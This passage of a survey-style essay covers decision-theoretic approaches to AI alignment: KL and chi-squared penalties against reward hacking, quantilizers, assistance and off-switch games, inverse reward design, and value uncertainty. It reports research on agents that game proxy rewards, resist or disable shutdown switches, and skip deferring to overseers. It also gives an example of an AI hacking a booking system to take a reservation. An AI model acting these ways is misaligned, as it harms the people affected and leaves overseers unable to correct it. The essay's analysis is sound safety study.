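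Satisficing can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that takes a random action that scores above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the base policy's average. This happens because nearly all the actions that pass a very high threshold do so through error.

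If errors are light-tailed and independent of a true value that has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit. This result requires independence. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is normally distributed and the errors are unbiased, but they occur only when the true value is within one standard deviation of the average. A very high score then almost always comes from an error on a mediocre option.

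Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model and 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found no way to exploit Starling at low divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible strings. They also expect errors in real reward models to depend on true value, so they conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why this kind of training has worked.

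### When the base policy is an imitation

The calculations so far assume that the base policy is the trusted behaviour. In practice, it is usually a model that predicts what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to such a model and still behave in ways its human demonstrators never would.

Suppose people never press a certain button, but an imitator trained on limited data assigns a 1% probability to pressing it. An agent that also presses it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

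Their main theorem shows that this problem is worse for an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs. For each hypothesis about how people act, there is another that makes the same predictions until some specified event that has never happened, and then predicts that they will get as much reward as possible. If describing the event, the reward and the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the first. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. After the event, an agent can follow the reward-seeking behaviour for the rest of its life with a total divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits.

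If Δ is 100 bits, the divergence is about 69 nats, the natural-log units developers usually use. Over a million tokens of text, that is less than 0.0001 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend considering the total divergence. More training data makes little difference, because it only forces the agent to wait for an event that takes longer to describe. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

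The theorem proves only that such policies exist, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether training finds them. The agent played a teacher, and a copy of the language model Mixtral played a student. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The base policy was also Mixtral. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from the base policy to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

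With 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowed divergence early to establish a pattern in which the teacher and student both say nothing. Empty replies count as neutral and earn 0.5 each, and the agent also learned to leave out blank lines so that more replies would fit. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same pattern with moderate success. A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour the base policy would show once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

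This is good evidence that an agent can easily push an imitator into a simple habit unlike human behaviour, but it does not confirm the whole theory. The experiment did not show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally as simple as the agent's silence, and a silent teacher is far from catastrophic.

Their remedy uses a more cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had designed earlier. It keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The imitator uses 60%, 30% and 0%, and asks a person for help in the remaining 10% of cases. If the set includes the true hypothesis, the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action. So if an agent's divergence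 from the imitator stays within a given limit, its divergence from the demonstrator does too.

The requests for help become rare over time. But the guarantee assumes that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses (realizability). Also, nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

### A stricter measure of distance

How an agent measures its distance from the base policy also matters. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r > 0 in the situations the base policy encounters. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. For example, average speed is a fair measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. But in a simulator, self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and left other drivers stuck.

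Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often two policies visit each state and take each action there. If μ and μ₀ are these frequencies for the agent and the base policy, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = E_μ[μ/μ₀] − 1.

Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. They prove that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

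With r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the true reward could fall by up to 0.25. For a quantilizer making a single choice, sampling from the top fraction q gives χ² = 1/q − 1. If the proxy is normally distributed and r is 0.8, sampling from the top fifth guarantees an improvement of at least 0.25, but sampling from the top tenth doesn't guarantee any.

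This penalty also blocks the trick that exploits heavy-tailed errors. Raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴ produces a KL divergence of 0.003 but a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion. In general, if the proxy's variance under the base policy is finite, a policy with a small chi-squared divergence from the base policy cannot gain much proxy reward.

Measuring visits instead of actions helps when small changes accumulate. In a diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually caused dangerous glucose levels. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

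| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

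For the chatbot, penalties on visits and on actions are equivalent, because each response counts as one step. Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its base policy. The chi-squared penalty achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about a tenth in the pandemic simulator. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose the penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which real designers cannot see.

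Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine this approach with the maxmin rule. Their agent maximises its reward under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They solve for that worst case exactly, which gives a guaranteed gain of

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

With r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1, this is 0.8 instead of 0.5. But both formulas reach zero when G = √((1 − r²) × χ²), so the new one gives larger guaranteed gains without showing that any more policies are better than the base policy.

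On the same five kinds of task, their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. Part of the improvement came from better engineering. Both methods train a second network to estimate how far the agent has strayed from the base policy. The older method trained this network too little, so its agent still visited states that the base policy never reached. Training the network for longer improved the older method too.

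The new agents were trained to maximise the worst-case score, so the comparison favours them. The score also leaves out runs that enter states the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features performed worse when the true reward contained a feature missing from the list.

### Where the standard or base policy comes from

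Satisficing relies on a standard that people set and on analysts' estimates and ranges, all of which people can openly debate and change. But the standard applies to a score, so it does not protect against a value error in the score itself. If the valley's people care about the marsh and the system does not know it, Plan B still appears to deliver 60 units, and the system will drain the marsh while meeting every standard. Lempert and colleagues want robust plans to do well under several measures of value, which would help only if someone thought to include a measure that counts the marsh.

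A quantilizer's standard for acceptable actions comes from human behaviour, so its designers don't have to list what could go wrong. People who do a task competently already avoid most harmful actions, including ones they would forget to mention. This is the quantilizer's main advantage over satisficing when we are unsure of the values. But the agent can rarely sample actions from real people, so it will probably sample from an imitation of them. If people never take a disastrous action but the imitation takes it 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take it 10% of the time.

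For language models, the base policy usually comes from a huge body of text, much of which nobody would choose as a guide to conduct. Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated cars had a better starting point, a standard model of human driving. Designers can also partly check an assumption of their method by asking people to rate a sample of the base policy's ordinary behaviour and comparing the ratings with the proxy. This is much easier than rating every extreme plan an optimiser might find.

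That check covers only the conditions in which people observed the base policy. If someone builds a dam above the valley, the managers' old habits may cause floods, and an agent that copies their actions will cause them too. An agent that tries to keep the river in familiar states may find that no available action does so. And if the task is one that no manager has ever done, such as moving a town, there may be no base policy to start from.

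## The case for staying uncertain about values and open to correction

An agent that faces a new task and has no trusted behaviour to copy can still ask people what they want. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should treat human behaviour as its main evidence about them.

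Russell's proposal is meant to replace the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed goal. Almost any fixed goal gives the machine a reason to avoid shutdown because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the agent compares what it expects to happen if someone presses the button with what it expects otherwise, then works towards the result it prefers.

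A machine that is unsure of its goal can have a reason to accept shutdown. If people try to switch it off, that suggests it has misjudged what they want, so stopping may be the best way to satisfy them.

### Assistance games

Researchers formalise Russell's idea as an assistance game. A human and an AI receive the same payoff, but only the human knows how that payoff depends on what happens. The AI starts with a prior over the possible payoff functions and updates it as it watches the human act.

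Russell gives the example of Harriet, who values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ, and her robot Robbie, who thinks every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, Harriet working alone would make two paperclips, worth $1.04, because one of each is worth only $1. But Robbie would take the two paperclips as a sign that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.52 = $47.84. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 more of each and the total is $51.

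Harriet therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. Robbie knows that she is choosing what to make in order to teach him about θ. A learner that assumed she was only maximising the value of her own two items would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5.

Such games are hard to solve when there are many possible goals, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a recent method, AssistanceZero, that gave effective help in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An agent can therefore work with a huge set of possible goals, although that set may still leave out what people actually want.

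### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study shutdown. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A perfect judge would approve the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

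0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.

The robot should therefore defer only while e is below 0.4.

The same reasoning works for other stakes. If an action brings a gain g with probability p and a loss l otherwise, and looks worthwhile on average, deferring beats acting when

e < (1 − p) × l / [(1 − p) × l + p × g].

In the valley example, Plan B yields 60 units if the water system is right that nobody minds losing the marsh, and −50 if it is wrong. Assuming its river model is certainly right, a system that is 80% confident about the marsh should defer to managers who err up to 17% of the time. At 95% confidence the limit is about 4%, and at 99% it is below 1%. A confident system will therefore ignore all but the most reliable overseers, even if its confidence is misplaced.

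Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also study a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She approves an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how unreliable she is. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

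Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

Here π′(U) is how quickly her chance of approving rises with the action's value. The first term is the benefit of her judgment, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. With μ = 1 and β = 1, the robot gains about 0.21 by deferring if σ is 2, but loses about 0.23 if σ is 0.5. Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

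Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot would then have little idea which actions to propose. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also lets the robot learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

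### A stated goal as evidence

An agent can also remain uncertain after people have told it what to do. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and others proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats a stated goal as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer chose a goal that works well in the situations she had in mind:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is how well an agent that pursued the stated goal in those situations would do, judged by the true goal. A higher β now means a more reliable designer. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the stated goal how likely each possible true goal is.

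In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls the example of a robot that meets lava for the first time. Suppose its designer tested it only on dirt and grass, and set a penalty of 1 for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. Goals that favor grass over dirt would explain her choice badly, so the robot can largely rule them out. But because her tests contained no lava, every possible value of lava explains her choice equally well, and the robot's belief about lava does not change.

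Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 per square. It can cross four squares of lava or go around on ten squares of dirt, each worth −1. The lava route is worth 0 on average and the dirt route −10, so a robot that maximised expected utility would cross the lava. A robot that plans for the worst of the possible values compares −40 with −10 and takes the dirt route. Uncertainty about values therefore does not make an agent cautious by itself, and in this example the robot avoids the lava because it uses the worst-case rule.

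This method is more selective than general pessimism, because the robot still crosses dirt and grass normally. But it would also avoid a new kind of square that was harmless or valuable, at least until it could ask someone. The method also depends on the robot recognizing that lava is new. If its sensors classify lava as red dirt, it will apply the known penalty for dirt and walk in.

### When the agent has the wrong model of people

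The main objection to Russell's approach is that even an uncertain agent may leave the true values off its list of possible ones, or misunderstand how people make mistakes.

Suppose the valley system assigns a 1% probability that people mind losing the marsh, and believes that managers make the wrong decision 5% of the time. The managers reject Plan B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that people mind rises to about 16%. Plan B still has an expected value of about 42, so the system would go ahead if it could. A second, independent rejection would raise the probability to about 78%, and the system would no longer choose Plan B. But if the system had started with a probability of zero, no number of rejections would raise it, and the system would treat each one as a mistake.

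Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that just obeys. They also found that this advantage can disappear if the robot has a wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are, and recommended erring on the side of obedience. In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed cases in which programming errors in the set of possible goals removed an agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argued that obeying such commands should depend on something much smaller and easier to check than an entire prior over human values.

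*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little error is needed before an AI does better by acting without asking. In its example, an AI assistant, Rob, is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If her answers were always accurate, asking first would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would say yes 90% of the time and those bookings would be worth 45 on average. But he might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself. If Rob thinks her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better to book without asking.

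By a standard theorem, free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off on average. Neth explains that deferring differs from receiving free information because Rob has to follow Alice's answer. If he could decide for himself after hearing it, he would be willing to listen, but with a 2% error rate he would make the booking regardless of her answer. Whether he defers therefore depends on his prior over her preferences, and Neth suspects that a good prior is as hard to specify as the right goal.

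Worst-case rules can make it harder to keep an AI open to correction. Neth notes that agents averse to ambiguity sometimes avoid free information. Something similar can happen with the action worth +1 or −1 if the agent knows only that the judge's error rate is between 0 and 0.5. The expected value of deferring could be as low as 0.1, so a maxmin agent acts without asking, which has an expected value of 0.2. A Bayesian who thinks every error rate in that range is equally likely calculates an expected value of 0.35 for deferring, and asks. If the maxmin agent also thinks the probability that the action is good could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, both acting and deferring could have negative expected values, so it does nothing. Its openness to correction therefore depends on which probabilities its designers include in the credal set.

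An agent can have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider an AI that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

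| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. But always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows.

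The AI in this example serves the human's interests, so its failure to ask is not in itself a fault. But she might not be able to tell from its behavior whether it has good values or is an AI with bad values that also avoids her off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* does not help her distinguish the two, because it assumes that the human and the robot want the same thing.

### Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

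Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, needs an assumption about how those goals lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in this assumption are harmless. They first counted a mistake as harmless if the inferred goal always has the same best policies as the true one.

By this standard, a learner that assumes people always act optimally is not robust to any deviation from its model. Boltzmann rationality is a more forgiving assumption, under which people choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. A learner that assumes this will correctly identify the best policies as long as people take every action occasionally and the best actions most often. If it must also rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about how noisy people's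 choices are.

Both learners also need the right discount rate for later rewards and the right model of how actions lead to outcomes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that small errors in either can cause large errors in the inferred goal. They had expected the resulting errors to usually be small. They measured the distance between two goals from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For the standard models of behaviour, any error in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in trivial environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of any error in the model of how actions lead to outcomes.

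A small mistake about how a person discounts the future can cause an error of any size in what a learner infers about her values. Suppose a learner assumes that a woman values $1,100 next year exactly as much as $1,000 now, and sees that she doesn't care whether a certain plan goes ahead. The plan might not affect her, or it might be a loan that gives her $1,000 now and costs her $1,100 next year. If the assumption is right, both explanations lead to the same choices, so it doesn't matter which one the learner adopts. But suppose she really values a dollar next year at 92 cents now. The loan would then cost her $12 on balance, so if the learner adopted that explanation, an agent that planned with her true discount rate would avoid the plan for no reason. The imagined sums could be a million times larger and still explain her indifference under the wrong rate, which would make the error a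 million times larger too.

These are worst-case results, and a good prior would give little probability to enormous loans that cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible goals could help, if the true goal remains among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites more encouraging experiments by Lawrence Chan and others, which found that wrong models of people can cause large errors in inferred goals but that better models reduce them. Improving these models is therefore worthwhile, even though the theorems rule out a general guarantee that a nearly correct model is good enough.

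People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human mistakes assumed that people follow a fixed policy. It studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. A farmer who tries a new crop may be experimenting, so the choice is weak evidence that she prefers it.

### What uncertainty can and cannot fix

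Dragan's talk discusses how a system can learn the wrong goal from accidental correlations in feedback. Suppose people like answers with a few emojis, and the training data contain no answers with hundreds of them. A system that settles on a single estimate of the goal might treat more emojis as always better. One that keeps a full distribution over possible goals would remain uncertain about whether hundreds are better than a few. Dragan thinks this kind of uncertainty is an important remedy for the problem.

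Staying uncertain about values and open to correction does not help when the feedback is consistently wrong. In one example, someone asks an AI for a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs-up. More feedback of this kind will make the AI more confident that people approve of what it did.

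In the off-switch game, an agent's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty, so a misspecified learner could become harder to correct as it grows more confident in its mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone. Keeping some uncertainty permanently would help, but the designers would have to know how much to keep.

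Better general knowledge does not remove the problem. Dragan used to worry that a robot cleaning a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards because the robot didn't know people valued it. She now thinks that language models know a great deal about what people want, but that developers can't reliably turn this knowledge into a training objective. When she asked a model whether it would make people falsely believe they were happy, it refused if she also asked for an explanation, but said yes if she asked only for a yes or no.

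### When to delegate to an imperfect agent

People often delegate decisions to others whose interests differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to delegate to an AI. Their answer is that it depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the range of options and problems available to it.

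The conditions for trusting an agent with every possible decision are very strict. Even if it has the right values, the person must "totally trust" its beliefs. For every quantity X and every threshold t, this requires

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where the outer average uses the person's own probabilities. If the valley's managers learn that the system expects a plan to yield at least 50 units, for example, they must expect at least 50 themselves. An agent that suffers from the optimizer's curse fails this test, because its highest estimates tend to be too high. If the agent's values may differ too, Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that anyone who learned exactly what it believed and valued would have to end up sharing its preferences.

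Delegating a particular decision requires much less. In one example, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each with equal probability. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it closed. Bob can find out one amount that the box does not contain, but he weighs gains and losses by their square roots, so he cares too little about the largest loss.

If Bob learns that the box doesn't contain −$400, he opens it, and Alice gains about $117 on average. If he learns that it doesn't contain $25, he also opens it, although she then loses $25 on average. In the other two cases he leaves it closed. Overall, his choices earn her about $23 on average, because she gains more from his information than she loses from his different values. She should delegate if he charges less than that. Herrmann and colleagues set his fee at $50 and conclude that she should still delegate, but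 at that price she would lose about $27 on average.

Delegating to an agent with no better information can still be worthwhile if the agent has access to more options. In one example, Alice has access to three boxes and would earn an average of 0.67 units per box by opening only those worth opening. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, which raises his average to 1.9. He could charge her 1 unit per box and she would still earn more by delegating to him. But access to more options can also do harm, since an agent with bad values may gain access to terrible options that people don't have.

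Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties are Bayesians who maximise expected utility, but admit that this is rarely true, especially of neural networks. They argue that full delegation would be even harder to justify if the agent were less rational and harder to understand. This is a reasonable defence of their warning about full delegation, but it gives less support to their case for limited delegation, because Alice's calculation works only if her beliefs about Bob are roughly right. They suggest that she could test him on repeated small decisions, but note that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The valley's managers could learn from experience whether to let the system schedule pipe repairs, but not whether to let it build Plan A.

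### Acting under rival moral views

Asking people what they want does not settle what to do when they disagree about what is right. Philosophers have proposed similar rules for a single person who is unsure which moral view is correct. One is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. Each view scores the available actions, and the agent averages the scores, weighted by the probability it gives each view:

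EC(a) = Σ P(view) × (score of a under that view).

Suppose the valley system assigns a 70% probability to the view that only harvests and homes matter, and 30% to the view that the marsh matters too. Plan B scores 60 under the first view and −50 under the second, while Plan C, the pipe repairs, scores 20 under both. Plan B's expected choiceworthiness is 27, which is higher than Plan C's 20, so the system chooses Plan B and drains the marsh. If Plan B scored below about −73 under the second view, the system would choose Plan C, even though it assigns that view only a 30% probability.

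This rule can therefore protect people from a mistaken majority view, but a mistaken view that assigns extreme scores can determine the choice. Suppose the system moves 1% of its probability from the harvest view to a third view, which scores Plan C at 0 and Plan B at −1,000. The system would then choose Plan C, and if the score for Plan B were low enough, it would do so even if the third view had a probability of one in a million. Rescaling the scores so that every view has the same spread prevents this, but reduces the influence of a view that correctly gives a disaster an extreme score. There is also no agreed way to put the scores of different moral theories on one scale.

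Nick Bostrom and Ord suggested a moral parliament instead. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. In a parliament of 100, a view with a 1% probability has one delegate, however high the stakes are according to that view. But under simple majority voting, the 69 delegates who care only about harvests and homes could drain the marsh every time. In one version of the proposal, a plan's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so Plan C would still have a 31% chance. This gives the majority a reason to compromise, perhaps by building the smaller scheme somewhere else. The minority could also give up votes on other matters to save the marsh.

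A moral parliament limits the damage from exaggerated stakes, while expected choiceworthiness gives more weight to serious harm that most views leave out. Neither rule helps if the correct view is missing from the list, since it then gets no weight and no delegates.

### Whether values form a utility function

Assistance games assume that people have a utility function, even if nobody can write it down. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue instead that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values when they need to make a choice, and that some of their values may have no common measure. The valley's residents might never have considered how much irrigation would make up for losing the marsh, and there may be no number for an AI to discover.

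An assistance-game agent would treat their hesitant and inconsistent answers as noisy signals of such a number. With enough answers, it would grow confident in an average that none of them would accept as a fair value for the marsh. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that allow utilities to be ranges or leave some options unranked. For example, if the marsh were worth somewhere between 20 and 150 units, an agent using such a model could recognise that people had not yet decided whether to go ahead with a scheme worth 110 before subtracting the loss of the marsh. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also keeps the structure of an assistance game but argues for incomplete preferences, so Russell's approach does not need a single number for every outcome.

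Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. A good water manager, for example, would not drain a marsh without consulting the residents, whatever the manager thought they wanted. This rule protects the marsh even if the system has badly misjudged its value, and the residents can inspect it more easily than a probability distribution over utility functions. But the rule only works if somebody thinks of it and the system interprets it correctly. The system might count a notice that nobody reads as consultation, or wait for a meeting while a flood threatens the town.

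## Whether cautious rules can still guide action

Expected utility always ranks an agent's options, because it gives each one a single number. But an agent that works with a set of probabilities may have no preference between its options, or new information may reverse its preferences in a way the agent could have foreseen.

### A reversal on the 90-ball urn

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A maxmin agent prefers a $100 bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow, because the first has a 2/3 chance of winning, while the second's chance may be as low as 1/3.

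Someone then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its credal set separately. If the urn holds k black balls, the chance that the ball is red is now 30/(30 + k), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The chance that it is black is k/(30 + k), which lies between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the agent would now prefer to have bet on red or yellow.

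Both bets pay the same on yellow, so the agent could have worked out before the draw that it would never regret choosing the bet on red or yellow. It chose the other bet anyway, and a trader can profit from this. Suppose the agent starts with the bet on red or yellow and pays $10 to swap it for the bet on black or yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent has paid $10 for a swap that made no difference. If the ball is not yellow, the agent pays another $10 to swap back, and has lost $20 to end up with the bet it started with.

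An agent that foresees the reversal will refuse the first swap, but it can then count on only a 1/3 chance of winning, instead of the 2/3 it could have had without hearing the announcement. It would pay up to about $33 to keep the announcer quiet. A more stubborn agent could ignore its new preference and stick with its first choice. Economists call the stubborn agent resolute, the one that foresees the reversal sophisticated, and one that doesn't foresee it naive. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* uses these labels to classify participants in an experiment, and rejects the hypothesis of Bayesian updating for more than half of them.

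### What each repair gives up

*Ambiguity Aversion under Maximum Likelihood Updating* sorts the proposed repairs by what they sacrifice. An agent cannot combine dynamic consistency, complete freedom in its attitude to ambiguity, and consequentialism, which here means ignoring what would have happened in cases that are now ruled out. (Moral philosophers use the same word for a different idea.)

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, give up consequentialism. After the news, their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, chosen so that its original plan still looks best. In the urn example, it could keep only the distributions with at least 30 black balls. The lowest probability is then 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent stays with black.

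The distributions the agent keeps depend on the bets it was offered. If the original choice had been between red alone and black alone, the agent would have picked red. After the same news, it could keep only the distributions with at most 30 black balls, and it would still prefer red. The payoffs still possible are identical in the two cases, but the agent prefers black in one and red in the other. The infra-Bayesian update also makes preferences depend on more than the payoffs still possible, since it includes what the agent would have earned if events had gone differently.

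In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restricted the credal set, requiring it to be rectangular. For the urn, this means that any possible chance of yellow can be combined with any possible chance of red among the other balls. Yellow has a chance between 0 and 2/3, and red has a chance between 1/3 and 1 if the ball is not yellow. The overall chance of red can therefore be anything from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst chance of winning a bet on black or yellow drops from 2/3 to 0, so the agent prefers a bet on red or yellow from the start. It never reverses its choice, but it ignores the known share of red balls, which had made the bet on black or yellow attractive.

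Other rules allow some reversals. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the distributions that made the news most likely. "Not yellow" was most likely if the urn had no yellow balls, so the agent now gives black a 2/3 chance and stays with its bet. But if it had chosen between red alone and black alone, it would have picked red before the news and switched to black after it.

Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments state dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better statement removes the conflict. If he is right, the urn example is a weaker objection to the maxmin rule than most theorists think. Designers would still have to decide what the agent does after the announcement. Bayes' rule settles this for an agent with a single prior, but a credal set and the maxmin rule do not settle it by themselves.

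### News that makes an agent less certain

Evidence can also widen the range of probabilities that an agent considers, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose you toss a fair coin without looking at it, and someone draws a ball from a box of black and white balls in unknown proportions. A friend who has seen both tells you "match" if the results are heads and black or tails and white, and "no match" otherwise.

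Let b be the chance of black. The chance of heads and a match is b/2, and the overall chance of a match is b/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2. The chance of heads is therefore b if your friend says "match" and 1 − b if your friend says "no match". Before your friend spoke, the chance of heads was exactly 1/2. After either message, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because b could be.

Before the message, a maxmin agent would accept a bet on heads that wins $1.10 or loses $1. It knows it will refuse the bet after either message, so it would pay up to 5 cents not to hear one. A Bayesian who thinks black and white equally likely keeps the chance of heads at 50% and takes the bet.

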